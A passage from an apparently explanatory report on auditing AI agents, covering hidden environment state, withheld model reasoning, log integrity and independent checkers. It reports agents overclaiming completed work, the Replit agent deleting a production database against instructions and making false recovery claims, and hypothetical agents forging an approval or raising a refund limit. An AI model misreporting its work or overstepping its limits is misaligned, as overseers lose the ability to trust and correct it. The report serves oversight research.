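A common solution is to replace outside services with simulated ones. If the email server is part of the sandbox, the auditor can read every message and delete them all afterward. This makes the test repeatable and safe, but the results depend on how closely the simulation matches the real service.

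### Fixed replies and ordinary software tests

A failure can be hard to reproduce because the model may make different choices even after the environment is restored. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes work at BMW and Amazon Web Services that addresses this by adapting ordinary software tests. Of the published frameworks, theirs comes closest to applying ordinary software testing to agents.

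The framework records a trace of each turn in a conversation, then uses assertions to check whether the trace contains the expected tool calls. It can also replace the model with a mock that returns prewritten replies. Tests start with single components, then cover how components work together, and finish with the complete agent. If a test fails, the later ones don't run, which saves time and the cost of calling the model.

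One case study covers an assistant for drivers. In a simple test, a customer gives a new phone number, and the trace must show that the agent looked up the customer and called the update tool with the right number. A longer test uses fixed replies for the first part of a conversation about winter tires, then switches to the real model. The agent must look up the available appointments and book a particular one.

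These assertions check the calls but not the resulting state. The phone number test would pass even if the update tool accepted the call but failed to save the number. If the test also queried the customer database, it would be a step check.

Fixed replies make a test repeatable by removing the agent's choices, so the test no longer shows what the agent would choose. In the refund example, a mock could always request a refund of 140 with "Lee" as the approver. The test would show that the tool accepts an unapproved refund every time, but not how often the agent would request one. The tire test is more useful for measuring that, since fixed replies bring the conversation to a chosen point and then the real model takes over. An auditor could repeat the real model's part many times from the same state and count how often the agent breaks a rule.

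Kohl and colleagues report that the tests made it faster to find the causes of failures, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. They didn't compare development with and without the framework. The driver assistant's tests covered 96% of its code, but that code is the program around the model, so the figure doesn't measure how many of the model's possible decisions the tests tried.

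## When the auditor cannot see the intermediate states

ADARE's tests can read anything on the test machine because the researchers own all of it. An AI agent may work in a bank's systems, call tools on another company's servers, and reason in text that its developer never receives. An auditor can then check after every action and still miss important facts.

### What may be hidden, and who hides it

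| What the auditor can't see | Who controls access | Usual reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Environment state, such as the approvals system in the refund example | The owner of the system | Other people's privacy, security, no means of exporting the data |
| Operations bundled inside one tool | The tool's developer or the company that runs it | Cost, context limits, trade secrets |
| Work delegated to another agent | The developer of the main agent, or the company that runs the other one | Context limits, trade secrets |
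| Earlier history replaced by a summary | The harness or the model's provider | Context limits |
| The model's reasoning | The model's provider | Preventing others from copying the model's abilities, privacy |

A context limit is a cap on how much text a model can take in at once. In many of the cases in the table, developers leave out detail because the model works better or costs less to run without it, not because they want to keep it secret.

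Privacy is a stronger reason for hiding environment state. The store's approvals system may also hold other customers' records, so the store could reasonably refuse to give an outsider access. But the auditor doesn't need full access to settle run C. The store could run a single query itself and report whether Lee approved a refund of 140 on that order.

Web search is a good example of a bundled tool. Anthropic's *Server tools* says that the company runs the search on its own servers and the developer sees the call and its result. In newer versions, according to the documentation for Anthropic's *web search tool*, Claude can write code that filters the results before they reach its context. Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* explains that the model would otherwise have to reason over full web pages. To save tokens (the units of text that providers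 charge for), a developer can also tell Anthropic to leave searches made from inside such code out of the response. If an agent then buys the wrong product, the auditor can't tell whether a page was misleading or the agent misread it. The response includes these searches by default, so an auditor who is consulted early enough can ask the developer to keep that setting.

When an agent delegates a task to another agent, a developer that runs both can log both. If another company runs the second agent, the main agent's developer may receive only the answer, which leaves more of the work hidden from the auditor.

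When a conversation passes a set length, OpenAI can replace earlier messages with an encrypted item that carries forward the important points and is "not intended to be human-interpretable". The developer may then stop sending the older messages. A developer who saved them can still give them to an auditor, but they don't show what information the agent still had. Suppose a customer asks early on for store credit only, and the agent later refunds the customer's card. The auditor can't tell from the saved messages whether the agent ignored the request or the encrypted item left it out.

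### What providers disclose of a model's reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act. In run C, this reasoning might contain a sentence about entering Lee's name without asking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold this reasoning from their customers.

| Provider | Raw reasoning | What a developer can request | What a developer gets by default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Only in encrypted form | A summary, written by a different model | No reasoning text on the newest models |
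| OpenAI | Only in encrypted form, or stored on OpenAI's servers | A summary | No reasoning text |
| Google | Only in encrypted form | A summary | No reasoning text |

The Anthropic row comes from the company's *Thinking* documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, return a summary by default. Several recent models may refuse if a developer tries to get around the restriction by asking them to repeat their reasoning in their answers. OpenAI has the same policy for models up to GPT-6.2. Google's equivalent page, *Gemini thinking*, covers models up to Gemini 3.5.

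The main reason for encrypting a model's reasoning is to prevent distillation, in which someone trains a model on the output of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* argues that the copy can gain the original's abilities without its safeguards, and that reasoning can contain private information. On several recent models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can pass it back to the model. An outside auditor who receives a transcript therefore gets encrypted blocks that neither the auditor nor a model on the auditor's account can read.

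These protections also interfere with a useful test, in which an auditor takes a finished run, changes one early tool result, and sees whether the agent would have acted differently. On Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic rejects a request if the messages before a block of reasoning have changed, unless the developer agrees to drop that block. From GPT-6.2 on, OpenAI removes reasoning that comes after an edited message. The auditor can still run the test, but only on an agent that has lost its earlier reasoning.

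Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can read everything it generates. A user in the forum thread *Purpose of response.reasoning_text* notes that OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss, gives full access to its reasoning. The large providers can also read their own models' reasoning, so an audit with the provider's cooperation could use it. However, the reasoning may not be a true account of why a model acted.

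### Two runs that look the same

A more careful judge can sometimes make up for a limited view by noticing clues that a careless one misses. But no judge can tell two runs apart if everything it can see of them is identical.

Let $O(R)$ be everything the auditor sees of a run $R$, including state readings, messages and any logs. Let $V$ be any method of turning that view into a verdict. Suppose that run $R_1$ followed a rule and run $R_2$ broke it, but the two look the same:

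$$O(R_1) = O(R_2).$$

The method then has the same input both times, so it gives the same verdict:

$$V(O(R_1)) = V(O(R_2)).$$

That verdict is wrong about $R_2$ if it is a pass and wrong about $R_1$ if it is a fail. $V$ can avoid an error only by declining to judge either run. The proof doesn't depend on how $V$ works, so it applies to any program, person or language model.

Randomizing the method doesn't help. If $V$ marks $R_2$ as failed with probability $q$, it marks $R_1$ as failed with the same probability. It is then wrong about $R_1$ with probability $q$ and about $R_2$ with probability $1-q$, and these error probabilities add up to 1.

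This is why GPT-5.6 Sol was right about exactly one action in each of Zhang and colleagues' 38 pairs.

For an auditor who sees only the store's database, runs A and C are such a pair. Knowing how common the fault is can improve the auditor's average accuracy without solving the problem. If 5% of large refunds lack approval, an auditor who passes all of them is right 95% of the time but catches none of the unapproved ones.

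### The same runs with parts removed

Hiding detail usually removes only some of the evidence. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) measured how much this affects language models that judge agents' runs. They measured Verification Transport, which means that a correct verdict on a complete run stays correct when the judge sees less of that run.

They used finished runs from four benchmarks:

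| Benchmark | Cases | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| AgentProcessBench | 250 | Whether a particular step was right |
| ATBench | 758 | Whether a run was safe |
| PlanRewardBench | 441 pairs of runs | Which run was better |
| AgentDojo | 754 | Whether the agent did the user's task without obeying instructions planted in the data it read |

Each judge saw the whole run, then a version with one block replaced by a marker, and then a version with the original block put back. No agent or tool ran again, so only the judge's view changed. Sheshanarayana and Goli chose the block in three ways:

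- **Bundled tool:** a block with at least two tool calls and their results appears as one larger action.
- **Delegation:** a block with at least one tool call and its result appears as work handed to another agent, although no other agent took part.
- **Summary:** a marker replaces earlier history, while recent events stay visible, including the last tool call and its result.

The marker in the summary condition contains no summary, so the experiment tests the effect of removing the history, not how well a written summary replaces it.

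Seven models acted as judges, each following four procedures. In the direct procedure, the judge gives a verdict. In the evidence procedure, it first decides whether it has seen enough to judge, and abstains if it hasn't. In the request procedure, it may ask for the missing block before giving a verdict. In the review procedure, it re-examines its verdict from the evidence procedure without seeing anything new, and may abstain.

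The main measure is the share of the judge's correct verdicts on the whole run that were no longer correct on the reduced version. Small differences in the totals below come from rounding.

| Hidden part | Correct verdicts lost | Turned into wrong verdicts | Turned into no verdict | Share of losses recovered with the block restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bundled tool | 31.0% | 13.4% | 17.7% | 87.9% |
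| Delegation | 30.9% | 13.2% | 17.7% | 86.9% |
| Summary | 20.3% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 79.8% |

Overall, restoring the block recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts and spoiled 5.2% of those that had stayed correct.

### Wrong verdicts and abstentions

An abstention prompts the auditor to look for more evidence, whereas a wrong verdict goes into the report. If the only evidence was in the missing block, abstaining is the right response. Counting it as a loss makes careful judges look bad, as the results for bundled tools show:

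| Procedure | Turned into wrong verdicts | Turned into no verdict | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 15.8% | 0.7% | 16.4% |
| Evidence | 10.6% | 24.0% | 34.5% |
| Request | 17.5% | 7.5% | 25.0% |
| Review | 9.4% | 39.9% | 49.3% |

Direct judges lost the fewest verdicts because they almost never abstained, but they were wrong more often than judges using the evidence procedure. The difference in losses was largest for Gemini 3.7 Flash on AgentDojo, which lost 6.4% of its correct verdicts with the direct procedure and 95.2% with the evidence procedure, probably because it abstained whenever the missing block could have contained a forbidden action. Restoring the block recovered 99.4% of those losses.

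Hiding part of a run mostly makes bad runs look good, which is the worse error for an auditor. On the benchmarks ATBench and AgentDojo, where the verdict is pass or fail, the direct judges passed 41.3% of the bad runs they had correctly failed on the full view. They failed only 6.6% of the good runs they had correctly passed. With the evidence procedure, the figures were 29.4% and 4.7%. This is probably because the evidence of a fault is often in one place, and the rest of the run looks normal without it.

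The request procedure also helped surprisingly little. Judges asked for the missing block in only 37.4% of cases, and they turned correct verdicts into wrong ones at least as often as the direct judges did, though this comparison is rough because each procedure starts from a different set of correct verdicts. A judge may not detect that it needs the missing detail, so an auditor who has the detail should show it from the start. Reviewing the same evidence again did more harm than good. On reduced runs, the review corrected 8.7% of the wrong or missing verdicts and overturned 28.5% of the correct ones.

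### How much detail has to come back

In a smaller test, Sheshanarayana and Goli tried three remedies on the lost verdicts of two models. They asked again with the same reduced view, restored only the order and names of the actions and tools, or restored everything. The table gives the share of lost verdicts each remedy recovered.

| Judge and benchmark | Asked again | Names and order restored | Everything restored |
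|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentProcessBench | 22.5% | 42.8% | 80.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, AgentProcessBench | 24.6% | 34.0% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ATBench | 33.1% | 53.9% | 81.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, ATBench | 30.2% | 47.2% | 73.6% |

An auditor who sees only a list of tool names, without values or results, can reach some verdicts but far fewer than with the full detail. For the refund agent, a log that shows only "refund tool called" would leave out the amount and the name in the approval field.

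The column for asking again is a reason to be cautious about the headline figures. Without any new information, the judge got between a fifth and a third of the lost verdicts right, so part of the original loss must come from judges answering inconsistently. Hiding more detail also had less effect than one might expect. Hiding about 75% of a block instead of 25% increased the losses on AgentProcessBench from 24.3% to 31.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and from 21.5% to 29.6% for GPT-OSS 120B. Sheshanarayana and Goli don't report how often a judge changes a correct verdict after seeing the same complete run twice, which would be a useful baseline.

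The judges weren't very accurate even with the full view. Their balanced accuracy, which gives each possible correct answer equal weight and counts an abstention as an error, ranged from 13.8% to 77.6% depending on the model, procedure and benchmark. On ATBench, where guessing would give 50%, most scores were between 51% and 66%. Many of the correct verdicts on ATBench may therefore have been lucky, and such verdicts could easily change when the judges saw less.

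The seven models were Gemini 3.7 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, and two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Gemma 4. None is among the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. A stronger judge would probably be more consistent and make better use of the evidence that remains visible, so the 31% may not apply to it. But it would still have to guess or abstain if the decisive evidence were gone.

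### Inferring hidden state from responses

When software testers can't read a program's state, they send it chosen inputs and infer the state from the outputs. Chow published a well-known method for finite state machines in 1978, and Lee and Yannakakis surveyed the field in 1996.

Suppose that an input $a$ in state $s$ produces an output $\lambda(s,a)$ and moves the machine to state $\delta(s,a)$. A sequence of inputs distinguishes two states if they respond to it with different outputs. Chow's method uses a set $W$ of sequences that contains at least one to distinguish every pair of states in the specification. For each transition, the tester does the following:

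1. Reset the machine and send the inputs that should bring it to the state where the transition starts.
2. Send the transition's input and check the output.
3. Send a sequence from $W$ and check that the outputs are those of the state the machine should now be in.
4. Repeat from the reset with the next sequence in $W$, because the last one may have changed the state.

A deterministic machine that passes every test behaves exactly as specified if the reset works and the machine has no more states than the specification. If it could have up to $k$ extra states, the tester must also try every input sequence of length up to $k$ between steps 2 and 3. With $m$ possible inputs, there are $m^k$ sequences of length $k$ alone, so testing soon becomes impractical.

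In the refund example, an auditor who can't read the limit could infer it from one refund request for 150 with the "approved by" field left empty. The tool rejects the request if the limit is 100 and pays it if the limit is 200. That payment is harmless in a sandbox that the auditor can reset, but not in a working store.

By sending inputs, an auditor can detect only differences that still affect the responses. After run B, the limit is 100 again, and the store responds to every later request as it would after run A. Chow's method identifies the machine's current state, which is enough to predict its behavior. It can't detect earlier changes that left no effect, which an auditor often needs to know about.

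An agent is much harder to test this way than a refund tool. It may respond differently to the same input, so one correct response doesn't show that the next will be correct. It also doesn't have a small, known set of states, because every message in its context can affect what it does. The auditor's questions become part of that context too, so they can change the agent's behavior. If the auditor asks "Did Lee approve this?" during run C, the agent may go and ask Lee. The auditor can avoid disturbing the run by asking in a copy of the conversation, but the agent may not act there as it would have in the original.

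Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents*, adapted the general idea to customer-service agents. Their software can start a new session, send a message and read the reply, but has no access to the agent's tools, instructions or database. It works in three stages:

1. A language model holds many conversations with the agent. Some repeat an earlier request, to see whether the agent handles it the same way.
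2. Another step labels each reply with an activity, such as "request confirmation", and connects activities that follow one another. The resulting graph for an airline agent had 46 activities and 54 connections.
3. The software leads a new conversation to a chosen activity and does something unexpected there, such as answering "yes" before the agent has asked for confirmation. A language model then judges the conversation as a pass, a fail or inconclusive.

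For each of four agents, the tests covered an average of 39 to 46 different points where the agent should check something before continuing. False-alarm rates were between 3% and 7%. Unlike Chow's method, this one gives no guarantee. Lin and colleagues aim for useful tests within a budget, not a complete model of the agent. They assume that the tester can reset the agent, and they acknowledge that no method that sees only the agent's text can detect behavior that never appears there.

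Run C could easily be such a case. The customer asks for a refund and receives it, and the chat may not show what the agent wrote in the approval field. Even a test that exposed the habit would not show what the agent did in that run.

### Checks that still work

An auditor can test environment state without access to the model's reasoning. Reading the limit after each action is enough to catch the tampering in run B, even if the provider encrypts the reasoning or the harness has discarded the early messages. The judges in Sheshanarayana and Goli's experiment lacked this advantage because they depended entirely on a transcript.

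When an agent delegates work or uses a tool that bundles several actions, the auditor sees the system's state only before and after the whole step. As with a script that makes many writes, the auditor can miss changes made in between. Triggers or counters can again supply much of the missing information if the owner of the environment allows them.

An auditor needs the original messages to check rules about what the agent said or asked, such as the price the airline customer agreed to. An auditor who may need these messages should arrange for the developer to save them before a summary replaces them.

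Even complete access to the environment doesn't settle questions of intent. The agent in run C may have entered Lee's name to deceive the tool, or it may have thought the field was for the supervisor on duty. The tool call and system state are the same in both cases, so by the proof above, no check of actions and states can distinguish them.

The auditor could get indirect evidence by running the task many times from the same starting state, with a clearer tool description that says the named person must have approved this particular refund. If the agent almost stops entering names without asking, misunderstanding was probably the usual cause. If nothing changes, that explanation becomes less likely. Either result would be evidence about the agent's general behavior, but it couldn't establish why the agent entered Lee's name in run C.

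Many rules don't depend on intent. The store requires approval for refunds above 100, and run C breaks that rule whatever the agent intended. Auditors can therefore base most expectations on effects and consider intent only when deciding how to respond to a failure. If the agent misunderstood the tool, the tool description should be clearer, but if it deceived the tool, it probably shouldn't be issuing refunds.

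## When the agent or its software writes the record

In the PECmd test, the researchers could check the tool's output against their own start times. An auditor of an AI agent often has only the harness's log and the agent's description of what it did.

Text that an agent writes can be a report about the world, such as "all tests pass", which an auditor has to check against the world. It can also be a plan, a summary or a note in a memory file that the agent or another program will later read and act on. Text used this way is part of the system state, and it can be wrong like any other stored value.

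The name in the refund tool's "approved by" field can be both a record of an approval and a basis for later actions. In run C, the field falsely lists Lee as the approver. Another agent might later read the entry, conclude that Lee makes exceptions for this customer, and act on that conclusion.

### Reports about finished work

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined reports from real conversations between developers and coding agents. Of 435 reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support. They also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted or corrected after users challenged them. Most of these (69%) overstated how much the agent had achieved.

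Many of the false claims accompanied real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user wanted updated hadn't changed. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy service was still running the old version. A postcondition could have caught either error by comparing the version in the pull request or on the server with the new one.

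State checks are less useful when the work consists of reading. Reading a file usually changes nothing in the environment, so an auditor can check an agent's claim to have read it only against a log of tool calls. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, and counted a file as covered if the agent saw even one line unique to it. The agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report either claimed full coverage or didn't mention the gap. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and newer models may do better. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

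An agent may also accurately repeat a false response from a tool. In a test from *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return to an online shop, received a forged success message, and declared the task finished without checking the order. An auditor reading only the transcript would have seen the same message, but querying the order would have shown that the return hadn't gone through.

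Asking the agent about the state is a poor substitute for reading the state. According to *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), asking an agent directly often gets it to supply a report it had left out, but doesn't get it to correct a wrong one.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted the application's production database, although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. He then tried to undo the damage. LatestLY reproduces posts from July 18 in which he describes the agent's statements about recovery and what happened next.

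| What the agent said | What turned out to be true |
|---|---|
| Replit's rollback function doesn't support databases | The rollback worked |
| The agent had destroyed every version of the database | A recoverable version still existed |

Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual and says Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. An auditor could test the agent's claim by restoring a backup to a separate copy of the database, without knowing why the agent was wrong.

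The agent's later confession is also a self-report. The AI Incident Database quotes Lemkin as saying that the agent "admitted it lied on purpose", but that admission came from the same system as the false statements, and nothing in the database could confirm the agent's intent. Lemkin also accused it of faking unit test results, an accusation that anyone with the code could check by running the tests.

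Secondhand accounts can be wrong too. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in an incident monitor with AI-generated text, says the deletion caused "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got the data back.

Missing reports may be a more common problem than false ones. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) gave small open-weight models tasks in which a mistake could destroy data, and measured the damage by comparing the database before and after. Of 739 trials with damage, at least 149 (20%) ended without a usable account of the damage. In 123 of these, the agent wrote no report, usually because it had reached its limit on turns. Of the 616 reports that agents wrote, at least 26 (4%) missed or denied the change. Kaya and colleagues advise operators to use a state diff, rather than the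 agent's report, to decide what to restore.

### Visible reasoning is also a report

Providers often withhold a model's reasoning, but even when an auditor can read it, it is the model's own account of why it acted. Researchers call reasoning faithful if it reflects what actually led to the answer. A common test asks the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favors a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer, the reasoning should mention it:

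$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{cases where the reasoning mentions the hint}}{\text{cases where the hint changed the answer}}.$$

Anthropic ran a test of this kind in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and the result depends heavily on the test. In *Lie to Me* (2026), three reasoning models were much more faithful than similar models without extended reasoning, but the experiment used only one type of hint and one set of questions. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that faithfulness varies with where and how the model receives the hint.

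Other methods alter the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or compare the reasoning with the model's internal activity. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that training a model to do better on one measure may not improve it on another. Current models also lack a standard set of results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic and OpenAI publish some faithfulness tests but use different methods, and that Google DeepMind doesn't include them systematically in its safety reports. An outside group has tested 18 frontier models, which suggests a common comparison is feasible.

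Hint tests measure what the reasoning leaves out, so they are mainly a reason not to draw conclusions from omissions. If the reasoning in run C never mentions approval, the agent may still have known about the rule. A sentence such as "I'll enter Lee because the field is required" would be a useful lead, but the auditor should still check the approvals system.

### Memory that drives later steps

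Many agents keep notes between tasks. In the main example in *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent has a stored record that a branch of a software project is unprotected. The branch has since been protected, but the agent relies on the old record and tries to overwrite the branch's history, which the project forbids.

Let $P$ be the agent's planner, $T$ the task and $S$ the records it retrieves from memory. Peng and colleagues call a record $r$ decision-critical if changing or removing only that record changes the action:

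$$P(T, I_r(S)) \neq P(T, S),$$

where $I_r(S)$ is the same set of records with $r$ changed or removed. A decision-critical record may be perfectly correct. It causes a failure when it is wrong or doesn't apply, the correct record would have led to a different action, and the action taken fails the task or breaks a safety rule.

The researchers tested the effect of one wrong record on 150 coding tasks, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner.

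| Memory | Correct and safe outcome | Runs with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| All records correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| One record wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| That record removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| One record wrong, with StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

Removing the record prevented most unsafe actions, but the agent then lacked information it needed for the task. StateWise tries to correct the record instead. Before an action with outside effects, it tests which records influenced the plan by changing or removing them one at a time. It then checks those records against the environment, or asks the developer about matters of preference, and writes any correction back to memory. The agent plans again, and a separate check examines the new action. The agent did better with StateWise than with correct memory, so part of the gain must come from the extra checking and replanning rather than from undoing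 the planted error.

Blocking the bad action leaves the wrong record in place. When the agent had to ask for approval before acting, it took no unsafe actions, but only 36% of the tasks had a correct outcome. The researchers also ran sequences of four tasks, clearing everything except memory between tasks. The agent completed 1% of the later tasks correctly and safely when the wrong record remained, and 92.7% after StateWise had repaired it.

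These tests planted one error at a time and used simulated developers, so they show how much damage a bad record can do, but not how often it happens. In 100 real coding sessions, a model found 60 possible cases of an agent relying on outdated information, and 40 of them remained after a check of the cited messages and their order.

The state diff should therefore include the agent's memory. An auditor should compare a new record with its source when the agent writes it, and check it again before an important action relies on it, because a correct record can go out of date. Suppose the agent in run B notes "refund limit: 200" while the limit is raised. The note becomes false when the agent restores the limit to 100, and in a later run the agent may promise a customer 150 without asking anyone. An auditor who included memory in a final diff would also be able to detect the tampering from the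 note.

The log of a run can also become the agent's memory. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that three widely used coding agents trust their saved transcripts when they resume a session.

### What a reader can learn from the harness's log

The harness usually writes the only detailed record of a run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asks whether someone who wasn't present can check such a record. The paper calls a record hearsay if the only evidence for it comes from the harness that wrote it.

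The audit began with the source code of 16 agent frameworks, including Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenHands. None keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework. Three keep a log that preserves old entries, but the framework writes that log itself. The other thirteen keep no such log. Claude Sonnet 5 made these judgments and had to quote the relevant code. A model from another company agreed on 15 of the 16 and gave the remaining framework partial credit. People rechecked some of the audit's other findings, but not these judgments.

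A developer could add a hash chain, in which each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so a later change to an old entry breaks the chain. Dai and colleagues added one to aider, a coding harness, and then made aider write false records. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never wrote. All 28 records passed the hash chain's check. A hash chain only detects changes made after the harness writes a record, so it can't detect that a record was false when it was written.

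Records can also be incomplete without tampering. If a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the harness SWE-agent rejects the reply and asks for a single call. It saves neither the reply nor the rejection. With GPT-5.5 as the model, an unmodified copy of SWE-agent omitted tool calls from its records on 19 of 28 runs. These omissions hide what the model tried to do, but they don't hide changes to the system, because SWE-agent had rejected the calls. Of 365 unaltered records from the study's five harnesses, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

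To find out what readers can learn from a record, the researchers had the five harnesses attempt 14 coding tasks twice each. Three models and a group of human volunteers read records of the 140 runs. For each run, they also saw the failing test's output from before the run and the final code change. For another question, the researchers made one alteration to each of 115 records by removing an item, changing one or adding something that never happened. Each reader had to say whether a record had been altered.

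| Reader | Named the fault in the code | Flagged altered records | Flagged unaltered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% of runs | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% of runs | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% of runs | 85% | 42% |
| People, by majority vote | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

The records were useful for finding faults. With only the final code, the models named the fault in at most 17% of runs. But readers were much worse at noticing that a record was false. Gemini caught the most alterations because it flagged so many records, including unaltered ones. If one record in ten were altered, only about 18% of the records Gemini flagged would be altered, compared with about 52% for Claude Sonnet 5, but Claude would miss half of the altered records.

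The models also overestimated how well their answers were supported. They had to quote the passages they relied on and mark whether anything other than the agent's own words supported their answers. The share of quotations they marked as having such support was 18 to 55 percentage points higher than the share that had it. An auditor who uses a model to review a log shouldn't rely on the model to judge how well its own conclusions are supported.

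### A second account of the run

A harness has to send requests to the model and act on the environment, whatever it writes in its log. Dai and colleagues put their own logging at both points, outside the harness's control. The resulting ledger is an independent record of every request and reply, every process that starts, and every file that changes.

Let $R$ be the set of entries in the harness's record and $L$ the corresponding set in the ledger. Apart from text that the harness legitimately adds, such as its own error messages,

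$$L \setminus R = \text{what the record left out}, \qquad R \setminus L = \text{what the record invented or changed}.$$

Software makes this comparison, so it doesn't depend on a reader noticing anything odd. The researchers set the rules before applying them to 84 new runs with GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It also correctly reported missing entries in 15 of the unaltered records, where SWE-agent had left gaps.

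In an earlier test, the comparison detected 109 of 115 alterations, but its false-alarm rate is harder to interpret. It flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records with only the exceptions the researchers had named beforehand, and one after they added more exceptions. The 84 new runs are therefore better evidence, although they used only three of the five harnesses.

The comparison was less reliable against a model that knew its rules. The model tried to add 100 false entries, and 35 got past the original rules. A stricter version caught all 50 attempts in the second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness.

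A harness could also give the model false results. In 14 runs, the researchers set the harness to change any failing test result to a pass before the model or the record received it. The false result also appeared in the ledger's copy of the model's messages. The environment side had logged the test program's exit code, a number that indicates whether it succeeded, and this exposed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failing result to change. An auditor therefore needs logs from both sides.

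Whoever runs the ledger could falsify it. For the GPT-5.5 runs, the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls matched the ledger. If no outside copy exists, the auditor has to trust the ledger's operator. The study covered only coding tasks of up to seven minutes, and longer runs in business systems would have more routes to log.

In run C, the harness's record is accurate, so comparing it with the ledger would reveal no discrepancy. Both would show that the agent entered "Lee" and never sent Lee a message. The comparison would give the auditor confidence that no request to Lee is missing from the record, but the auditor would still have to apply the approval rule.

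### Checking without the agent's account

An agent's explanation can also influence the person or model that checks its work. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for long desktop computer tasks that avoids this by keeping the explanation from the checker. When the main agent declares a task finished, a separate checker receives the user's original request and access to the machine. It has no access to the agent's messages, plan or reasons for stopping, or to the expected answer. If it finds a problem, it sends the agent back to work, up to three times.

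In one task, the agent had to import 14 events into a calendar. A downloaded file contained all 14, but the checker found only eight in the calendar's own storage. An agent's statement that the import was complete couldn't have affected the result, because the checker received no such statement.

The researchers ran StateAct with Claude Opus 4.8 on 108 tasks, and 105 reached the checker. The benchmark's own scoring showed which results were fully correct.

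| Checker's final verdict | Fully correct result | Flawed result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 28 | 68 |
| Reject | 1 | 8 |

The checker's rejections were usually right, but 68 of the 96 results it passed were flawed. Only 14 of those flaws were of a kind the checker was meant to catch, such as a result saved in the wrong place. Most of the others were wrong values. The checker worked from the same sources as the agent, so if it interpreted them the same way, it reached the same wrong answer.

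Even so, removing the checker lowered the share of fully correct results from 26.9% to 23.1%. But hiding the agent's account from the checker only prevents the agent from persuading it, and both can still misunderstand the task in the same way. Giving the checker an expected state that someone has worked out separately would help with that.

An auditor could apply the same separation after each step:

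1. A logger outside the harness captures the agent's tool call.
2. Software selects the postcondition and the list of forbidden changes for that tool, which someone wrote before the run.
3. A checker with read-only access compares them with the system state, including the agent's memory. It doesn't see the agent's messages or reasoning.
4. Once the verdict is fixed, the auditor compares it with what the agent said.

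After the refund in run C, the checker would look for Lee's approval of 140 and find none. The fourth stage would show whether the agent had told the customer or the store that Lee had approved it. It would also show when an agent said it had refused a request but made the change anyway.

Yang, Jian and colleagues ran their checker only when the agent declared a task finished, so their results don't show how well it would work after every step. Using a language model for every check would also be expensive, since StateAct's main agent averaged about 57 turns per task, not counting its helpers. An auditor could use the model only for questions such as whether a note in memory accurately summarizes its source.

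## What an auditor can conclude when the checks pass

If the store's refund agent works for a month with a step check after every action, and every check passes, the auditor knows that each value the checks read was as required at the time. The store would probably like to make a broader claim, such as "a supervisor approves every large refund". To judge that claim, the auditor has to know what it covers and whether the checks covered every refund. If the claim extends to next month, the auditor also needs to know how much the agent's behavior varies from run to run.

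### Making a claim specific enough to check

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if whoever makes it settles four things before anyone reads the records:

- the policy, including its version
- the actions and the period that the claim covers
- the records that would settle it, which the auditor must be able to obtain, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

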